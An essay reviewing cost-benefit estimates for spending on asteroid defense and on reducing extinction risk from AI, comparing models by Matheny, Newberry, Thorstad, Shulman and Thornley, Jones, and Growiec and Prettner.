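Here *P* is the chance of an impact in the next century, *D* is the expected number of lives lost, and *A* is the chance that early detection averts the loss. For asteroids of 1 to 10 kilometers, *P* was 1 in 5,000 and *D* is 1.9 billion, a quarter of the world's population. That makes 3,800 expected deaths a year, close to the figure from 1997. Newberry sets *A* at 1 in 20 as a placeholder, which gives $31,600 per life.

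Newberry assumes only a 1% chance that an impact from one of the largest asteroids would kill everyone, because people live in so many environments and might survive a long impact winter. If humanity stays on Earth, with 10^14 future lives at stake, the surveys cost $18,000 per life. At 80 years per life, that is $225 per life-year, about 90 times Matheny's figure, even though the surveys cost far less than $20 billion. Newberry's figure is higher mainly because Matheny assumed such an impact would certainly cause extinction. If humanity instead spread through the solar system, each dollar would have saved about 500 million lives in expectation.

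Newberry also estimates the value of another $1.2 billion of survey work, but leaves out some of the factors used for the earlier surveys. Both figures omit the 1-in-20 chance of averting the damage, and the one for large asteroids also seems to omit the 1% chance of extinction. The bottom row of the table adds these factors back.

| | Asteroids of 1 to 10 km | Asteroids of 10 km or more |
|---|---|---|
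| Chance of impact per century, before the surveys | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1.5 million |
| Cost per life, past surveys | $31,600 | $18,000 |
| Remaining chance over the next century | 1 in 120,000 | 1 in 150 million |
| Cost per life, further surveys, as published | $75,000 | $1,800 |
| Cost per life, further surveys, factors restored | $1.5 million | $3.6 million |

The corrected costs are still below the $10.7 million that the EPA assigns to a statistical life, but they are hundreds of times higher than the roughly $3,500 that Newberry says the most effective charities need to save a life.

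Matheny's estimate is also out of date. With a remaining impact risk of 1 in 150 million, the $20 billion system would cost $375 per life-year, or $37,500 if only 1% of such impacts caused extinction.

As the surveys advanced, NASA's planetary defense budget rose by more than 4,000% in the ten years to 2019, according to the title of an article by Casey Dreier of the Planetary Society that Newberry draws on. From a base near the $4 million that Posner used, that would be more than $160 million a year. NASA first tested deflection in 2022, when its DART spacecraft struck Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 meters across, and shortened the asteroid's orbital period around a larger one by about half an hour. A 10-kilometer asteroid has roughly 250,000 times the volume of Dimorphos.

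### A short future

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that people who think humanity is in great danger should value each reduction in that danger less. If another disaster will probably kill everyone soon, stopping an asteroid adds few years to humanity's expected survival.

The argument uses a simple model in which every century has the same value, *v*, and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. An action that lowers this century's risk by an amount *f* is then worth

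*f* × *v* / *r*

In Matheny's calculation, asteroid defense lowers the probability of extinction this century by 1 in 2 million (*f*), and a century contains 1 trillion life-years (*v*). If the risk of extinction is 20% per century, the expected future is five centuries long, counting this one, and asteroid defense costs $8,000 per life-year. The cost rises to $20,000 if the expected future is two centuries long, and to $40,000 if it is one.

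All of these costs are below Matheny's threshold of $100,000, so a government that accepts it should still fund asteroid defense. The objection is stronger against the claim that preventing extinction is a far better use of money than anything else, because a charity that saves a life for $3,500 pays less than $100 per life-year if the person lives another 40 years.

But the danger may be temporary. Carl Sagan called the present a "time of perils", which humanity might leave behind once it learns to control its most powerful technologies. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century after that, Thorstad's formula for this case gives about $50 per life-year with Matheny's numbers. If the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, the cost is about $290. If it lasts fifty centuries, humanity almost certainly won't survive it, and the cost returns to $8,000.

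Thorstad doubts that risk will fall so sharply. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but estimates of high risk rest mainly on engineered diseases and artificial intelligence, which could spread between planets. Hopes that humanity will grow wiser lack detail. These are good reasons not to assume safety, but the reply requires only a modest chance that the danger will end. If there is a 1-in-10 chance that it ends after two centuries, the expected benefit is about 17 times what it would be if the danger never ended, and saving a life-year costs about $470.

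### Disasters that leave survivors

Matheny's calculation treats extinction as special because it removes every future generation. Parfit made the same point when he judged that the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war. Alexandrie and Eden challenge this with standard population models. If the number of births is proportional to the number of people, a disaster that kills a quarter of humanity leaves every later generation a quarter smaller than it would have been. The loss is then a quarter of the loss from extinction, however long the future is.

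This would make the smaller asteroid impacts matter most. Before the surveys, the 1-in-5,000 chance of losing a quarter of humanity meant an expected loss of 1 in 20,000 of the whole future population. The expected loss from the largest asteroids was at most 1 in 1.5 million, one seventy-fifth as much.

The argument also applies to saving one person. If a child saved today has as many descendants as anyone else, the population stays one person larger for as long as humanity lasts. Over Matheny's 1.6 million years that adds 1.6 million life-years, so a charity that saves a child for $3,500 pays about a fifth of a cent per life-year. *The discount rate is not zero* makes a similar comparison but assumes a shorter future, and estimates that saving one life today affects another 93 people.

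*Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective*, an Effective Altruism Forum summary of the argument, extends it to public budgets. A government that cares only about living people should divide its money so that an extra dollar does the same amount of good whichever risk it is spent on. If each disaster shrinks the future by the same proportion as the present, that division is also best for future generations, and preventing extinction deserves no extra share of the money.

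This raises the value of the alternatives to asteroid defense without changing the number of life-years it saves. The size of the increase depends on whether populations recover. If people had larger families after a disaster because land and food were plentiful, the loss would fade, and only extinction would be permanent. Thorstad notes that most economists think population no longer follows resources in this way. Still, over 1.6 million years, even a weak tendency to recover would greatly reduce the number of life-years added by saving one child. If the population loss shrank by 1% per 30-year generation, saving a child would add about 3,000 life-years instead of 1.6 million. At $3,500 per child, that comes to $1.17 per life-year, still less than half of Matheny's $2.50.

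## Cost-benefit estimates applied to risk from AI

Risk from AI is harder to assess than risk from asteroids because there is no record of past disasters and nobody knows what it would cost to make a very capable system safe. The research group AI Impacts used spending on asteroids and climate change to guess the cost of reducing extinction risk. Later estimates take the probability from experts' judgments and the cost from government budgets or simple assumptions.

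The higher probabilities also meant that large sums could be justified by the lives of people now alive, without counting future generations. Matheny's asteroid risk came to about 66 expected deaths a year among people then alive, so his case depended on future generations. Toby Ord puts the existential risk from AI at 10% over the next century, which would mean about 8 million expected deaths a year if such a catastrophe killed everyone.

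### A $400 billion package

Shulman and Thornley start from Ord's estimates for the coming century: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

That is about 1.85% per decade if the risk is spread evenly. By their definition, a global catastrophe kills at least 5 billion people, out of a world population of fewer than 9 billion. An American's chance of dying in one over the decade is therefore about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

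They propose a package of US measures that includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, a network to monitor wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Each American's risk of death then falls by about 0.055 points:

0.055% × 330 million people = 181,500 lives

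181,500 lives × $7 million = $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10 = $646 billion

These inputs are deliberately cautious. The $7 million was the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for the value of a statistical life (VSL). The calculation also puts all costs at the start of the decade and all benefits at the end. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive. With a VSL of $11.8 million, a 3% discount rate and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

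The 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk is a judgment. To defend it, they imagine a huge set of worlds that fit the present evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. That would remove about a twentieth of the risk they estimate. Even with the cautious inputs, the package would break even at a reduction of about 0.06 points, which leaves some room for error.

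But the result is of little use for judging spending on AI safety. The itemized costs come to about $320 billion, including up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance and some $300 billion for biological threats. Shulman and Thornley argue that the biological measures would be worth their cost even if they only prevented pandemics like Covid-19. The whole 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk could therefore come from those measures. The $10 billion for AI would break even if it lowered the risk of global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. That is a small reduction, but the calculation includes no evidence that AI safety research would achieve it.

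### Whether to count future people

Shulman and Thornley object that Matheny counted future generations as beneficiaries but compared the cost per life-year with a threshold that reflects what living people will pay for themselves. At $100,000 per life-year, his 8 billion life-years would justify spending up to $800 trillion to halve a one-in-a-million risk, which is several times annual world output and more than any electorate would agree to spend.

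They make the same objection to the longtermist argument in general. If the loss of future generations outweighs almost everything else, a government should pay researchers to avoid slightly risky technologies and maintain permanently isolated underground colonies. It should also cut pensions and medical care to fund these measures, but voters would remove any government that tried this.

Ord disagrees, arguing that people can matter equally whenever they live without the present generation owing them unlimited sacrifices, just as people can matter equally wherever they are born. He also thinks extinction could be especially bad because it would break a partnership between generations that stretches far into the past. He makes a moderate proposal to raise spending on existential risks at least 100-fold, from less than a thousandth of a percent of world output, and perhaps eventually to 1%.

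Thornley answered that such arguments don't give governments a cut-off for how much a measure must lower the risk per $1 billion to deserve funding. Ord's reply shows that concern for future people need not lead to extreme policies, but Thornley's answer explains why an economist would still leave those people out of the calculation.

Shulman and Thornley count future generations indirectly, through what living people would pay on their behalf. If Americans are willing to pay an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where a few survivors could wait out a catastrophe and rebuild.

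### Jones's spending rule

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones assumes that AI will be developed and asks what share of national income should go to making it safer. He cites both Posner and Matheny but starts from Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP to limit a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. At a VSL of $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over 10 to 20 years, that comes to roughly 5% to 10% of income a year. That is what eliminating the whole risk would be worth, but spending may eliminate only part of it.

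Jones therefore models a person who divides income between consumption and safety before a one-time risk of extinction. The best share of income to spend on safety, *s*, satisfies

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, and $10 million is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%,

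0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

Parson's criticism of Posner leads to the same rule. In dollars, the result is $1,000 per person.

The full model assumes a 1% risk ten years from now. It also assumes that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. On these assumptions, Jones calculates that it is best to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. Halving either the risk or the VSL lowers this figure to 8.3%, while counting one future generation as large as the present one raises it to 29.5%. Like Posner's doubling, this adjustment counts far fewer future people than might ever live.

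Because the inputs are so uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for them. In a March 2025 draft, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in 33.1% of the runs. In the published chapter, Jones still finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, again reports an average just above 8% and zero in about a third of runs.

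### When the best amount is zero

Spending nothing is best when the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it. In Jones's baseline, removing all the removable risk would be worth 60% of one year's GDP. He multiplies this by the number of years of spending (10) and by the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate (0.5). The result is 3, and he recommends spending whenever it exceeds 1. If spending were a fifth as effective, the result would be 0.6 and the best amount to spend would be zero.

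This test appears to leave out most of the cost. Suppose a country spends 1% of its GDP every year for ten years. By Jones's approximation, that removes about 5% of the removable risk, which is worth 3% of one year's GDP. The test compares this benefit with a single year's spending, 1% of GDP, but the spending over ten years totals 10% of one year's GDP.

The 15.8% figure has the same problem. Over ten years it adds up to 1.58 years of GDP, more than twice Jones's estimate of the value of removing all the removable risk. If every year's cost counts, the first dollar buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety in the baseline case, and the best amount to spend is zero. The share of simulations in which the best amount is zero would also rise well above a third. The simpler 1.8% rule still holds if the 1.8% is a total for the decade. For the United States, that is about $34 billion a year, close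 to the yearly cost of Shulman and Thornley's package.

None of this means that safety research is a waste of money, because the baseline assumes that spending does very little to reduce risk. It implies that $400 billion, about 1.3% of a year's US GDP, would lower the risk by less than 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect the same sum to lower it by at least 0.1 points, although their estimate also covers pandemics and nuclear war. If $400 billion did cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 points, each American would pay about $1,200 for a benefit worth $7,500 at Jones's value of life.

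The recommendation therefore depends mainly on how effectively spending reduces the risk, which is the input with the least evidence. Dozens of studies support the value of a statistical life (VSL). Surveys provide some evidence on the risk itself, including one of 2,778 AI researchers whose median estimate of the probability of extinction or something similarly bad was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Nobody has observed how spending changes the risk of extinction, and Jones puts a question mark beside the 0.01 in his equation.

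The cost of safety is also hard to define. Lashkari points out in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* that most proposals for reducing the danger would affect the development of AI itself. If a safety rule delays a useful medicine, the cost of the rule includes the benefits lost during the delay.

### Comparing AI with asteroid spending

In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones, Chevalier (2025) agrees that society should spend much more but doubts that governments value preventing extinction as he does. She applies a version of Posner's inverse method to asteroids, solving for the value of a life instead of the probability. By her estimate, the United States spent about $3 billion and halved the risk of a devastating impact. Over ten years, that lowers each American's risk of death by 1.2 in 100,000, which saves about 4,100 lives at roughly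 $0.75 million each. Jones's figure for the same ten-year horizon is $7.5 million.

Her estimate assumes that every impact it counts would kill all Americans, even if the asteroid were just large enough to destroy a city. If city-sized impacts are left out and larger asteroids kill a quarter of the population, as Newberry assumes, the implied value of a life rises to about $4.9 million. Counting benefits after the first ten years would lower that value again. The gap between what the government spends and what the VSL would justify may therefore be much smaller than tenfold.

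Chevalier's point about who benefits is stronger. People who stayed home during the pandemic mainly protected themselves, and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. A country that makes AI safer protects everyone, so other countries can wait for it to pay. They may also speed up their own AI development if that country slows down. Shulman and Thornley argue that a $1 trillion measure that cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would fail their cautious test for the United States alone, but that a group of countries could share the cost and each gain more than it paid.

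### Counting AI's benefits

A government could also avoid the risk by not developing the technology, at the cost of losing its benefits. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare a world that grows at 1.75% a year with one in which AI takes over key decisions and raises growth to 30%, but may kill everyone at the outset. The highest acceptable risk is

1 − (value of the slow-growing future ÷ value of the fast-growing future)

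They conclude that humanity should not develop the technology if the risk exceeds 0.28%, assuming a 3% discount rate and what they consider realistic risk aversion.

Risk aversion here measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At their preferred level of 1.5, a person who consumes *C* times the bare minimum for survival has a yearly welfare of

2 × (1 − 1/√*C*)

A person's welfare never exceeds 2, however rich they become. The published thresholds match a starting *C* of about 47,000, at which welfare is already 1.99. Even limitless wealth could therefore raise it by only half a percent, which isn't worth much risk.

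That starting value is hard to defend. It looks like an American's yearly consumption in dollars, which would put the bare minimum for survival at $1 a year. It also implies that a year of life is worth about $20 million, whereas a VSL of $10 million spread over 40 years gives $250,000 a year. Choosing *C* to match $250,000 instead raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 17%. That is higher than the median estimates in the survey of AI researchers, so the conclusion reverses for anyone who accepts those estimates.

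The result is just as sensitive to risk aversion. At a risk aversion of 1, where welfare has no ceiling, Growiec and Prettner's acceptable risk is 45%. Jones (2025) reports a similar pattern from his earlier work. Assuming 10% growth, he found an acceptable risk of 33% at a risk aversion of 1, but 2% or less at 2 or 3. If AI also halved death rates from disease, even very cautious people would accept a 25% risk, because they care about their total risk of dying, not whether the cause is cancer or AI.

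People may be willing to take a gamble and still pay to improve the odds. Growiec and Prettner calculate that people with a risk aversion of 1 would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever, to eliminate a 10% risk of immediate extinction. They could afford this because the economy would be growing at 30% a year.

### Several catastrophes at once

Most of these estimates treat one danger at a time or add several together. The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that this can mislead, because preventing every catastrophe may not be worth the cost even if preventing each one alone would be. Each large project leaves people poorer, which makes the next sacrifice more painful. For example, if AI, pandemics and nuclear war each justified giving up 40% of income, people could not pay to prevent all three, because the total would be 120%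 of their income.

One precaution can also make another less useful. Shulman and Thornley imagine a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the chance of an outbreak, and early detection would halve the chance that an outbreak ends in catastrophe. Either measure alone would reduce the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but adding the other would reduce it by only a further 0.25. They infer that the first well-chosen measures provide most of the benefit, so a government that considered only living people would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that gave great weight to the future.

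### What is spent now

Politicians have begun to use the estimates. In *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), a lecture from May 21, the minister Andrew Leigh used the work of Jones and of Growiec and Prettner to argue that societies spend too little on preventing extinction. He argued that companies profit from more capable AI, while the benefits of safety go largely to rivals, other countries and future generations. He did not propose a budget.

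Leigh also cites Tseng, Chen and Hwang (2025), who show how strongly the value of preventing a catastrophe depends on the discount rate and long-run growth. The discount rate has much less effect on estimates that count only living people.

The available totals for spending on AI safety are old. Growiec and Prettner cite about $50 million worldwide for 2020, and Shulman and Thornley put the figure below $100 million a year. Gilson puts 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion, over 3,000 times the higher of those figures. Spending has surely grown since then, and a tenfold increase from $100 million would bring it to $1 billion a year, about what Shulman and Thornley's package includes for AI annually. Government support has not grown steadily, though. Chevalier noted in September 2025 that Congress and the president were maintaining funding for planetary defense in their 2026 budgets while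 cutting spending on risks from AI.
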